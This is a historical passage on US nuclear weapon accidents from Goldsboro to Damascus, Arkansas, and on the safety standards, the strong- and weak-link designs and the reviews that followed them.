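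Engineers add backups because two independent parts seldom fail together. Let *r* be the chance on a given day that the radar goes silent although there is no attack, and *b* the same chance for the bomber. If the two are independent, the chance that both go silent is *r* × *b*. But if a bomber accident can silence both, with probability *c*, then, for small probabilities:

chance of a false double silence ≈ *r* × *b* + *c*

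Suppose, for illustration, that *r* and *b* are each one in a thousand and *c* is one in a hundred thousand. Independent failures would silence both on one day in a million. Adding *c* raises this to eleven, so nearly all of the danger comes from the backup. SAC could have avoided much of it by using an aircraft without bombs, since the crew did not need them to watch a radar station.

This hazard could have started a war only if a bomb had produced a nuclear yield close to the radar and leaders had responded before anyone could establish the facts. Podvig (2025), writing about the Soviet arsenal, judges that in most cases an accidental detonation would probably not have led to nuclear escalation. That seems right for a farm in North Carolina, since no Soviet planner would open a war with a single bomb there. It is less convincing for Thule, one of the few places where a single explosion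 would have made military sense as a first strike. The timing could also have made matters worse, since North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* two days after the crash.

Sagan's argument shows that planners had to ask whether a backup could cause the failure it was supposed to detect. It does not show that the United States should have done without one, given how useful the bomber had been in 1961. The accident at Thule did not produce a false warning, so SAC could easily have treated it as just another aircraft fire.

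### What the accidents changed

SAC kept flying airborne alert for another seven years after Goldsboro. Before the crash, Sandia had designed a modification to remove the cords that pulled out the bombs' safety pins, and Stevens writes that the kits already existed but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, the Air Force withdrew this type of bomb from deployment until it had made the change. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that such repairs reached the weapons promptly. The bomber's wing also had a known fault that was awaiting repair. Engineers learned from the accident that an accidental drop could mimic a deliberate one, but much of the accident's effect was to speed up repairs that people already knew were necessary.

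Palomares had a larger effect on the airborne alert flights. Within two weeks, Spain banned American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to end airborne alert altogether, partly to save more than $100 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs resisted, and the two sides settled on about four flights a day. An Air Force committee under Edward Teller recommended a mechanical safety device inside warheads, along with better instruments for detecting plutonium and locating lost weapons.

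Airborne alert ended the day after Thule, according to Weaver. The Department of Defense later attributed this to the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Stevens doubts the official explanation for the earlier cuts to airborne alert, writing that they came "supposedly" because of cost and missiles.

The Goldsboro accident in 1961 was not enough to end airborne alert, even though a bomb there came closer to a nuclear explosion than any did at Palomares or Thule. The United States then had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles, and without the flights it would have had to rely on bombers that an attack might destroy on the ground. By 1967 it had more than a thousand such missiles and a fleet of missile submarines, so it could end the flights without giving up much. Thule probably determined when they ended, because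 McNamara's side could then point to a second contaminated ally. The accidents also strengthened the case for design reforms, including the numerical safety standard of March 1968, although officials had begun discussing that standard in 1967, before Thule.

### What officials told the public

Officials were more reassuring in public than in private. After Goldsboro, the Air Force told reporters that the bombs were unarmed and posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. Wellerstein reports that in January 1963 McNamara told a closed meeting of defence and diplomatic officials that only luck, "literally the failure of two wires to cross", had prevented a nuclear explosion in the country. Weaver quotes military statements from the time of Palomares that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". Jones's memo became public only in 2013.

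The official response at Palomares gave no evidence about whether a warhead could explode in the next crash. Air Force spokesmen at first would not admit that the service had lost a bomb, and one referred to "the thing that is not a bomb". In March the American ambassador swam in the sea nearby to show that the water was safe. In April the Pentagon showed reporters the recovered bomb, hoping that the sight of it would calm people.

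The crash at Thule, two days before a Danish general election, exposed a different deception. Denmark governed Greenland and officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory, and its government insisted that American bombers did not carry them over Greenland. In 1995 the public learned that a Danish prime minister had privately signalled in 1957 that he would not object to American nuclear weapons there.

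In 1985 a State Department historian studied the Palomares and Thule accidents for lessons. The official who introduced the study took overseas deployments and the risk of accidents as given, and looked mainly for lessons in managing the next emergency.

### Contamination and compensation

The clean-ups left plutonium behind at both foreign sites. At Palomares, American crews removed the most contaminated soil and ploughed much of the rest under. Decades later, Spanish surveys found areas where contamination still exceeded acceptable levels, and the government fenced off about 40 hectares. Spain wants the United States to remove roughly 50,000 cubic metres of soil. The two governments signed a non-binding statement of intent in October 2015, but the removal had still not begun by 2025. At Thule, the Department of Defense reported normal readings after the clean-up, but Danish scientists have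 since found plutonium in the seabed below the crash site. It mostly stays in the sediment, and they judge the risk to people to be low.

The United States settled more than 500 claims from residents of Palomares after the crash, mostly for lost crops and property. Danish workers from Thule spent years seeking recognition for illnesses they blamed on the clean-up. In 1995 Denmark paid about 1,700 of them 50,000 kroner each, without accepting that radiation had made them ill. It has been hard to determine whether it did, because estimated doses were low and good individual measurements were lacking.

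American veterans faced the same difficulty. About 1,600 servicemen had helped at Palomares, many with little protection. The Department of Veterans Affairs used dose estimates to reject claims, and veterans disputed those estimates in court. In August 2022 Congress passed the PACT Act, which covers people who took part in the clean-up at Palomares or Thule. Those who develop one of the listed cancers no longer have to prove that their own dose caused it.

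## The one-in-a-million safety standard for warheads

In March 1968, two months after the crash at Thule, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would make a warhead's parts malfunction and cause a nuclear explosion. The United States had far too few accidents to check that figure by counting them. Engineers at Sandia needed another way to show that a warhead was safe enough, and they began by burning warhead parts to see how the parts failed.

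### The odds the public might accept

Officials had been trying since the 1950s to decide how often the public would tolerate an accidental detonation. In an early military study, analysts assumed people would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters such as earthquakes. According to Weaver, they recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 per year for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and one in 125 per year for an atomic bomb. In a second study, analysts gave a figure of one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon kept in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, their figures over a decade were one in five for a hydrogen bomb explosion and 100 percent for an atomic one.

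In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman describes a standard based on expected deaths, under which accidental detonations should kill no more Americans in an average year than hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes do. He declines to endorse it. Expected deaths alone can hardly explain the limits for hydrogen and atomic bombs, which differ by a factor of 800, because a hydrogen bomb would then have to kill 800 times as many people as an atomic bomb. The analysts probably gave extra weight to a single enormous disaster. We can't be sure, because the 1955 Army study on which the Sandia report built seems to be lost, as Hellman notes in an article for the Federation of American Scientists.

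The comparison with earthquakes was weak in any case. Unlike an earthquake, an accidental nuclear explosion can result from a government's decision to put bombs on aircraft, and it could be mistaken for the start of a war.

### Walske's criteria

By 1967, a typical specification for a new warhead already included a limit of one in a million on the chance of a premature detonation. Walske chaired the committee through which the Pentagon dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, and Stevens recounts what bothered him about the figure. Nobody had written down whether it applied to each weapon, to the whole stockpile or to each year. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, then

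national risk ≈ 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/100

No politician could defend a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers had in fact meant one in a million per accident. Walske therefore separated accidents from everyday handling and set a much stricter limit for the latter. His letters of March and April 1968 contain three main criteria:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
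- In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the chemical explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions gives a national risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens thought was probably acceptable. The third criterion defined one-point safety numerically, using a yield limit of four pounds. The Coulomb-C test of 1957 had produced about a quarter of a million times that yield. Walske also required the nuclear design itself to provide one-point safety, without an added device.

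The criteria's limits for normal conditions and accidents covered malfunctioning parts, but not someone deliberately sending a warhead the correct arming signals. The limit per accident did not cap the number of accidents. The criteria also set no numerical limit on the scattering of plutonium, which had happened at Palomares and Thule. Stevens commissioned a group to look for one, and its members concluded that any limit the public would accept would constrain warhead design intolerably. A panel under the physicist Sidney Drell still found no such limit 22 years later, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

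Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. He seems to have believed that existing designs more or less met them.

### What 32 accidents can prove

By the official count, the United States had 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. Suppose that each accident had the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 32 without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)³². The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

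(1 − *p*)³² = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

So the record is compatible with a chance of detonation as high as about 9 percent per accident, some 90,000 times Walske's limit. At 9 percent, 32 accidents would produce about three detonations on average, and having none would be lucky but not astonishing. Confirming one in a million at the same level of confidence would take about three million accidents in a row without a detonation, and the country had been having about one accident a year.

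The number of accidents is uncertain. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) notes that the Department of Defense listed 17 accidents in 1968, 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. The 1980 list omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, at least two of which the department had announced at the time. Adding all four lowers the bound only to 8 percent. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study which found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Many of those incidents were presumably too mild to count as trials, but even if every weapon counted as a full trial, the bound would be about one in 400, which is 2,500 times the limit.

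A more serious problem is that the 32 accidents were not alike. In several of the early ones the bomb had no nuclear core installed, so they provide no evidence about the safety of later sealed warheads. If half of the 32 were excluded for this reason, the bound would rise to about 17 percent. The calculation also gives a bomb without a core the same weight as the one at Goldsboro, where a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Some crashes involved four or five weapons, which can't be counted as independent trials. Designers also kept changing the warheads, so a good safety record with one type was weak evidence about the next.

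The true chance may have been far below 9 percent, but no one could tell from the accident record whether a warhead met the standard or missed it by a factor of ten thousand.

### Burning the parts

The obvious alternative was to calculate the risk with a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of failures that would lead to a detonation. Engineers assign a probability to each failure and combine these to estimate the overall risk. Pentagon contractors did this and reported results as low as one in 100 billion. Stevens, who became head of a new nuclear safety department at Sandia in July 1968, found such numbers "unsupportable" because nobody could have collected the data needed to justify them.

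His staff also tested the limits of the method. To avoid security restrictions, they drew up the wiring of an imaginary electric stove whose switches worked roughly like those of an early nuclear weapon, and named the project HOTPOINT. They then used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to search for ways the circuit could fail dangerously, but there were far too many to examine. Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to put probability estimates on their safety analyses, though they still used fault trees to lay out the logic.

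Donnell singles out an accident in December 1964 at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana. A B-58 bomber was turning onto an icy runway when the jet blast of the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. Its landing gear struck a concrete light base and then an electrical manhole box. The aircraft caught fire, and parts of all five nuclear weapons aboard burned. No planner would have predicted that sequence. The engineers concluded that they should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in the same accident, possibly in the worst order.

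Stevens's department had been asking how a weapon would behave in a fire, but nobody could answer that for every fire. It began asking instead whether a weapon could be made to behave as its designers had predicted. Stevens wanted an argument that people could check by looking at the hardware. He imagined laying the safety parts on a table, stating how each would behave, and inviting sceptics to prove him wrong.

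That required knowing how parts fail. Between 1969 and 1972, safety engineers and materials specialists at Sandia heated the materials used in weapon components, starting with samples such as the plastic coatings of copper wires and moving on to complete circuit boards sealed in plastic. They had hoped to produce a handbook of predictable behaviour, but the results were alarming. Plastic that insulates at ordinary temperatures can char in a fire and start to conduct. Every combination of board and sealing plastic they tested was liable to short-circuit within a certain range of temperature and heating time.

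According to Donnell, earlier designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. But some short circuits could spread and increase the danger. One of the boards that failed came from a warhead that had just completed development, and the factory had already built about five. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall them, and engineers added fuses to limit the current.

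The department collected the charred boards, wires and switches in what became known as the "burned board" room and took Sandia's managers and visiting Pentagon officials through it. According to Weaver, the exhibits showed that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, a melted board could make connections its designer had never drawn, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The engineers could learn by trial and error on a scale the laboratory could tolerate, because they let only parts of a warhead fail. Their successors have continued the demonstration in a "Burned Board" briefing, which two Sandia engineers gave as a conference tutorial, *Nuclear Weapon Safety*.

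### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

This work led to enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), a design approach that Sandia had developed by 1972. It entered service in 1977 on a version of the B61 bomb, but fitting it to the rest of the stockpile took far longer. ENDS rests on three principles, which Donnell describes in general terms.

Isolation means keeping energy that could set off the warhead away from the parts essential to a detonation. Designers put those parts inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity from a damaged aircraft or a lightning strike. They call the space inside the barrier the exclusion region.

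A weapon also has to work, so there must be a way through the barrier. Incompatibility means that only energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to produce can open it. The switch at Goldsboro did not meet this requirement, because a short circuit could turn it. In an ENDS weapon, robust switches called strong links block the way in. One opens the path only when it receives a complicated pattern called the unique signal, which shows that a person intends to use the weapon. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Another strong link responds to the motion of a real flight to the target.

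Because no barrier survives every fire, designers also rely on inoperability, which means that the warhead becomes permanently unable to detonate before the barrier gives way. They choose a part that the warhead cannot work without, such as a capacitor, and make it a "weak link" that fails at a temperature well below the one that would damage the strong links. In a fuel fire, the weak link fails while the strong links still hold, so any stray electricity that later gets in cannot detonate the warhead. Designers place the strong and weak links close together so that the same fire reaches both.

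The weapon's safety then depends on which of two events happens first, and the designer does not need to know how the fire began or how long it will burn. Melting points and similar physical properties are much easier to measure than the probability of every possible crash.

The link to Walske's number is a multiplication. The Drell panel reported that analysis and tests gave confidence, over a very broad range of accidents, that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead less than once in a thousand times. With two independent strong links,

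1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is at least closer to what experiments can confirm. By the arithmetic used for the accidents, confirming it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of three million. But Donnell warns that no number of destructive tests would be enough by itself, because nobody can be sure that the tests resemble the next accident. The multiplication also works only if the links fail independently. The Thule bomber had shown that a single accident could defeat a system and its backup together, and two switches in the same burning bomb could also fail together. The weak link is there partly to guard against this, at least for heat. Weaver concedes that true independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

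### Always and never

Military commanders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they have proper orders to use it and never to explode otherwise. This is the always/never problem. The two aims conflict because any switch that can block a stray signal can also block a real one.

A simple example shows why engineers thought the trade worthwhile. Suppose a switch lets a stray signal through in one accident out of a thousand, and fails to close in one real use out of a thousand. Adding a second, independent switch of the same kind cuts the chance of a stray signal getting through in an accident to one in a million, while the chance of a dud only doubles, to about two in a thousand.

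The armed services were not convinced. In 1958 Sandia's engineers wanted to fit a new missile warhead with environmental sensing devices, switches that close only under the forces of a real flight. That October, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND Corporation memorandum, also called for more such sensors. Stevens, who worked on the warhead, recalls that the switches were first meant to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. An Army officer objected that they might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at the critical moment, so the engineers turned the sensors round to respond to the launch instead. An Air Force safety group endorsed the idea, but the Army never accepted that the devices were necessary.

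The Army's worry was reasonable. The calculation with two switches assumes that failures are random and that a bad switch spoils only one weapon, but a design error can spoil all of them. Stevens gives an example from the Navy. A physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had hurriedly designed a mechanical safety device for a warhead, and engineers had tested it in ordinary air. Without oxygen inside the sealed weapon, the sliding metal surfaces developed more friction than the spring-driven motor could overcome. The device, meant to prevent accidental detonation, had made the warheads less reliable. Inspectors found the fault during routine checks of the stockpile. The repair was expensive, and Stevens recalls that the Navy was slow to forgive the mistake.

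Safety measures could also reduce a weapon's performance. Between 1968 and 1970, a Sandia project called CRESCENT studied an "accident-proof" bomb. The team considered a very strong case with thermal insulation to keep the chemical explosive from detonating in a crash. It would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably dislike. The project's more lasting result was a switch that responded to a train of pulses instead of a steady voltage, a forerunner of the unique signal.

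Official policy did not specify how much performance to give up for safety. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) aimed for a "satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and operational use, and a 1984 Pentagon directive still called for maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". In practice the balance favoured "always". Commanders most feared that weapons would fail in wartime, and the lack of any accidental detonation seemed to show that existing weapons were safe enough. The same priorities affected Sandia. Before Walske issued his criteria, Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore site, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that Sandia had many more people assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the memo and kept a single copy on file, but they set up the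 safety department soon afterwards.

### A probability that comes from an argument

The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation is at most one in a million if the weak link fails when it should, the strong links are as good as the tests suggest, and nothing defeats them together. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash by counting past crashes, but there are no accidental nuclear detonations to count, so the warhead figure is only as reliable as these assumptions.

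The engineers have mostly admitted the limits of the one-in-a-million standard. The Drell panel wrote that there was "nothing magic" about the figure, and that it was physically impossible to confirm it for all contingencies. Donnell says that some aspects of any design fall short of the perfection that the phrase "assured safety" implies. Weaver makes a bolder claim, that a properly implemented ENDS design meets the criteria in any kind of accident, but this depends heavily on what counts as proper implementation.

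Defenders of the number say it was useful even though nobody could measure it. Designers could never meet a target of one in a million with one good switch, so they had to provide separate safeguards and explain why the same event would not defeat them all. The target also gave reviewers something definite to criticise. At Sandia, Donnell writes, the designers alone have to prove that a weapon is safe, and everybody else is supposed to challenge them. The Drell panel wanted the same rule in disputes between departments, so that a lack of evidence of danger would not count as proof of safety.

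This defends the method well, but the figure less well. The formula that Ord and colleagues used for the ignition of the atmosphere also applies here. To illustrate, if there is one chance in a thousand that the safety argument contains a serious mistake, and a mistaken design would detonate in one accident out of a hundred, the mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times Walske's limit. A designer who claims one in a million is also claiming to be very unlikely to have missed anything important, and the burned boards had shown how much competent engineers could miss.

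A similar problem arose in the late 1980s over one-point safety and related questions about the chemical explosive. Until then, computers could simulate the start of an accidental explosion only in two dimensions. Faster machines made more realistic three-dimensional calculations possible, and the Drell panel reported that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading. For some warheads already in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the laboratories had believed. ENDS could not remove this danger, because an impact or a fire can set off chemical explosive without an electrical signal.

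## The Titan II explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, and the slow repair of the stockpile

In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw out its nine-megaton warhead, which did not detonate. Sandia had developed the ENDS safety system eight years earlier, but this warhead dated from the early 1960s and did not have it, nor did most of the American stockpile. The government took about another decade to deal with older weapons that Sandia's engineers had been warning about since 1974.

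### Earlier accidents in the silos

The Air Force kept 54 Titan II missiles in underground silos in Arkansas, Arizona and Kansas. Together they carried 486 megatons, more than all countries' atmospheric tests combined had released. According to Knight (2020), in *AMC Heritage*, a crew could launch one in less than a minute. The launch was that quick because the missile's tanks were already filled with a fuel, Aerozine 50, and an oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide. Both are toxic, and they ignite on contact, so a leak could kill the crew or destroy the missile.

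The deadliest Titan II accident happened near Searcy, Arkansas, on 9 August 1965, while contractors were strengthening a silo against Soviet attack. The Air Force had removed the warhead but left the missile fully fuelled. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas's *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*, a welder accidentally hit a hydraulic line with his welding rod, and the spray caught fire. Fifty-three of the 55 men in the silo died, nearly all from lack of oxygen. The power failed and the elevator stopped. Time's *Toll of a Titan* reports that two men became wedged on the only ladder and blocked those behind them. The air conditioning also stopped, and the silo warmed to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, ten degrees above the oxidiser's boiling point, before it began to cool.

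Investigators blamed human error, but also poor ventilation, the lack of other exits and an elevator with no separate power supply. The Air Force suspended similar work at other Titan II sites during the month-long investigation, and put the silo back on alert 13 months after the fire. It later moved the missile to the site near Damascus, where it exploded in 1980.

The Titan II's designers meant it to serve for ten years, according to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*. By the late 1970s the missiles were well past that age and their seals were corroding. In January 1978 a leak at the Damascus site sent a 3,000-foot-long cloud of oxidiser vapour across a highway, and four people fell ill. That August an oxidiser leak at Rock, Kansas, killed two airmen and injured about thirty others. The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980* cites an Air Force count of 125 accidents at Titan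 sites between 1975 and 1979.

The Air Force mostly responded by repairing the damaged site. Crews quickly fixed the leak near Damascus, but the silo at Rock was still being refurbished years later. The Press' *Missile maintenance man* (1978) reported that Kansas politicians wanted the Defense Department to investigate safety procedures at missile sites generally. In 1980 a group of airmen went outside the chain of command and asked civilian officials for help. According to UA Little Rock's *Countdown to Disaster*, they feared for their lives and thought the Air Force was not taking the ageing missiles seriously. The explosion came before the officials could act.

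### The night of 18 September 1980

At about 6.30 p.m. two airmen were in the silo to check the pressure in an oxidiser tank. A new rule required them to use a torque wrench, but they had left it in their truck on the surface, so one of them used a ratchet with an eight-pound socket instead. The socket slipped off, fell about 80 feet, bounced and tore a hole in the missile's first-stage fuel tank, and fuel began to pour into the silo.

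According to the public broadcaster WHRO, the Air Force had no procedure for a punctured tank, and the leaders of the Strategic Air Command spent the next eight hours trying to work out what to do. The leaking fuel tank was at the bottom of the missile, below the oxidiser. If the missile collapsed as the tank emptied, the fuel and oxidiser would mix and ignite. Sending people in to prevent this would expose them to explosive vapour.

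Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* gives the sequence of events:

- By 9 p.m. the Air Force had evacuated the crew, and about an hour later its security police began moving people out of nearby homes.
- Two airmen, Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin, later went back to find a way in. They cut through a fence and broke open a steel outer door with a crowbar, but could not open the inner blast doors.
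- Senior Airman David Livingston and Sergeant Jeff Kennedy entered next to measure the fuel vapour, and found it at the maximum reading.
- At about 3 a.m. on 19 September they had just returned to the surface when the missile exploded.

Knight adds that commanders had told Livingston and Kennedy to go back in and switch on an exhaust fan. Either a spark from electrical equipment or the collapse of a tank could have ignited the vapour.

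The explosion threw the silo's 740-ton door about 600 feet. Livingston died later that day, and 21 other people were injured in the explosion or the rescue. The warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate. It was damaged but basically intact, with no detectable leak of radioactive material.

People disagreed about how much danger the warhead had posed. Military leaders said it could not detonate unless someone in the control centre changed the setting of a safety switch, and nobody had. A safety engineer who had worked on the Titan II thought that extreme heat or some other unforeseen condition could have overpowered that one switch. Engineers had disagreed in the same way about the bomb at Goldsboro. The Damascus accident did little to settle the argument, because the explosion threw the warhead clear of the silo and so did not expose it to a long fire.

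### Inquiries, a reprimand and the end of the missile

The Air Force's policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of a nuclear weapon, even at the scene of an accident. According to UA Little Rock, the Air Force would not give even Vice President Walter Mondale a straight answer. A congressional inquiry later recommended changing the policy and improving communication with local officials, who had to protect residents without knowing what was in the silo.

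The same inquiry judged the Titan II "safe and supportable" and in good physical condition, according to Aviation Week's *February 2, 1981* (1981). That may have been a fair description of the hardware, but it did not address the larger problem that a dropped tool could destroy a sound missile and nobody had planned for it.

The Air Force's own accident investigators wrote a much more detailed report, which ran to more than a thousand pages and included testimony from 92 witnesses. When the journalist Eric Schlosser asked for a copy while researching *Command and Control*, his 2013 book about the accident, the Air Force told him it no longer had one. He found a copy among a former congressman's papers in Kansas.

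The Air Force reprimanded Kennedy and then, in May 1981, awarded him a medal for heroism. Hukle, Devlin, Livingston (posthumously) and two others received the same medal.

Replacing the silo would have cost an estimated $225 million, so the Air Force filled it in. A year after the explosion, the Reagan administration announced it would retire all the Titan IIs. UA Little Rock links the decision to concerns about the ageing missiles, while *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) attributes it to Reagan's strategic modernisation programme, which introduced the MX missile.

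The slow pace of the retirement suggests that modernisation mattered more than the accident. The Air Force began deactivating the missiles only in 1982 and kept the last one on alert until May 1987, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought they were too dangerous to keep. The accident probably made it harder to argue for extending their service again, so it may have hastened a retirement that was coming anyway.

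### Sandia's warnings from 1974

Bob Peurifoy became head of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and reviewed the safety of the stockpile. He told his superior, Glenn Fowler, that every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft needed new safety devices. He said Sandia could no longer presume the weapons were safe, though he did not say they were unsafe. Fowler agreed, but when the two men briefed Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, most were indifferent or hostile. Some objected that a refit would imply the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years.

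Fowler took the matter to the government later that year. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes his letter to Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, headed "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Sandia's staff then spent years showing officials the burned circuit boards. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a group critical of the weapons programme, wrote in a tribute to Peurifoy that the staff briefed more than 5,000 people.

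They worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert. Its warhead, the W69, had entered the stockpile in 1972 without ENDS. The bombers stood fuelled and loaded, and crews practised starting the engines quickly. An engine fire or an aircraft crash on a nearby runway could reach the missiles. On 15 September 1980, three days before the accident at Damascus, a bomber loaded with these missiles caught fire during an alert exercise at Grand Forks, North Dakota. It burned for about three hours while the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The missiles stayed on alert for almost ten more years.

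In 1985, a presidential task group under William Clark looked at the delay. It noted that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to improve stockpile safety, and called it "distressing" that the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

### Insensitive high explosive

Insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, made it less likely that a fire or impact would set off a warhead's chemical explosive, a danger ENDS could not reduce. The conventional explosive in warheads can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, whereas the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. Even if a warhead is one-point safe, an explosion turns its plutonium into particles small enough to inhale. The House Armed Services Committee's Drell panel estimated in 1990 that such an explosion could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one for a fire.

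Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. The military accepted this disadvantage for most bombs, but not for submarine missiles or for nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit inside a gun barrel.

In 1983 the Defense and Energy departments agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless military requirements ruled it out. That year officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, the new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, which allowed the missile to carry eight warheads to its full range. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to give up one warhead or perhaps 10 percent of the range, or accept a modest cut in yield. Officials also thought the safety benefit would be negligible, because submarine missiles are kept in isolated places.

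The Drell panel doubted this last judgement. The W88s sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant can detonate. If someone dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine, fragments of the motor might hit a warhead from the side at several points at once. The one-point safety standard does not cover that case. A propellant that would not detonate was available and would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

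### The Moe review and the Drell panel

In July 1988 an Energy Department review group under Gordon Moe reported that "attention to safety has waned". It warned that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until the government resolved the outstanding problems. In 1989 the department set up an interagency safety committee, and Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the secretary of energy.

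Articles in the *Washington Post* made the concerns public in the spring of 1990. On 8 June the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, announced that the SRAM-A would be removed from the alert bombers. The House Armed Services Committee asked Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster for an independent review. All three were physicists with experience in weapons policy, and Foster was a former director of the Livermore laboratory.

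The panel reported in December. It praised the armed services' professionalism and the lack of any accidental nuclear yield, but was concerned that serious issues "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. Only 52 percent of the weapons in the stockpile had ENDS, 18 years after Sandia had developed it, and only 25 percent had insensitive high explosive. The panel saw no technical reason to delay any longer in fitting ENDS to every weapon, or in fitting insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits to all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a metal shell that can contain it, even if it melts, for several hours in a jet fuel fire.

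Most of the panel's other proposals concerned who could raise an objection. The existing safety groups usually had a chairman from the service that would use the weapon, and most of their members reported to that service, so an officer who pressed a safety complaint could damage his career. The panel wanted each weapon to have a "red team" of people from both departments who had not worked on its design. The team would look for dangers the designers had missed and could take unresolved disputes to the two secretaries. The panel also proposed a joint advisory committee of experienced civilians and retired officers, similar to one in Britain, that would report directly to the secretaries.

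### Kidder's disagreement

Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, had given Congress his own assessment three months earlier. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* he agreed that the stockpile needed improvement, but he thought handling weapons differently could remove much of the danger. The crashes at Palomares and Thule had scattered plutonium because bombers were flying with nuclear weapons aboard. Kidder wanted the government to stop moving nuclear weapons by air in peacetime, keep loaded bombers away from busy runways, and retire old weapons sooner. Upgrading the electrical safety of an older warhead would not require a nuclear test, because the parts involved are outside the nuclear package.

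The sharpest disagreement was about new designs. The Drell panel wanted the laboratories to study warheads that would keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until someone armed the weapon. Kidder accepted that this would nearly eliminate the risk of scattering plutonium. But he warned that developing such a weapon would take a very large number of nuclear tests and set back arms control, and that the weapon would perform less well.

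The physicist Frank von Hippel compared the two reports in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* and found little disagreement about the faults in the existing weapons. Kidder gave weight to a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which the Drell panel had not addressed. To von Hippel, the panel seemed to fear that an accident with plutonium would turn the public against nuclear weapons, as it had turned against nuclear power. He also pointed out that in 1990 safety had become the weapons laboratories' main argument against a test ban. Some of the people calling for safer designs therefore also had an interest in continued testing, though that doesn't make the laboratories' technical concerns wrong.

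### What retirement solved

The end of the Cold War removed much of the problem before the laboratories could redesign anything. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and put their weapons into storage. He also ordered the nuclear artillery shells destroyed and tactical nuclear weapons removed from ships.

Kidder (1991) reviewed the effects that December in an update to his *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. He graded 31 types of warhead, some already due for retirement. Twelve had neither modern electrical safety (ENDS), nor insensitive explosive, nor a fire-resistant pit, and only three had all of them. After the planned retirements, every remaining type would have both ENDS and insensitive explosive except three missile warheads: the W78 on land-based missiles and the W76 and W88 on submarines. He estimated that giving those three insensitive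 explosive would take 11 to 13 nuclear tests.

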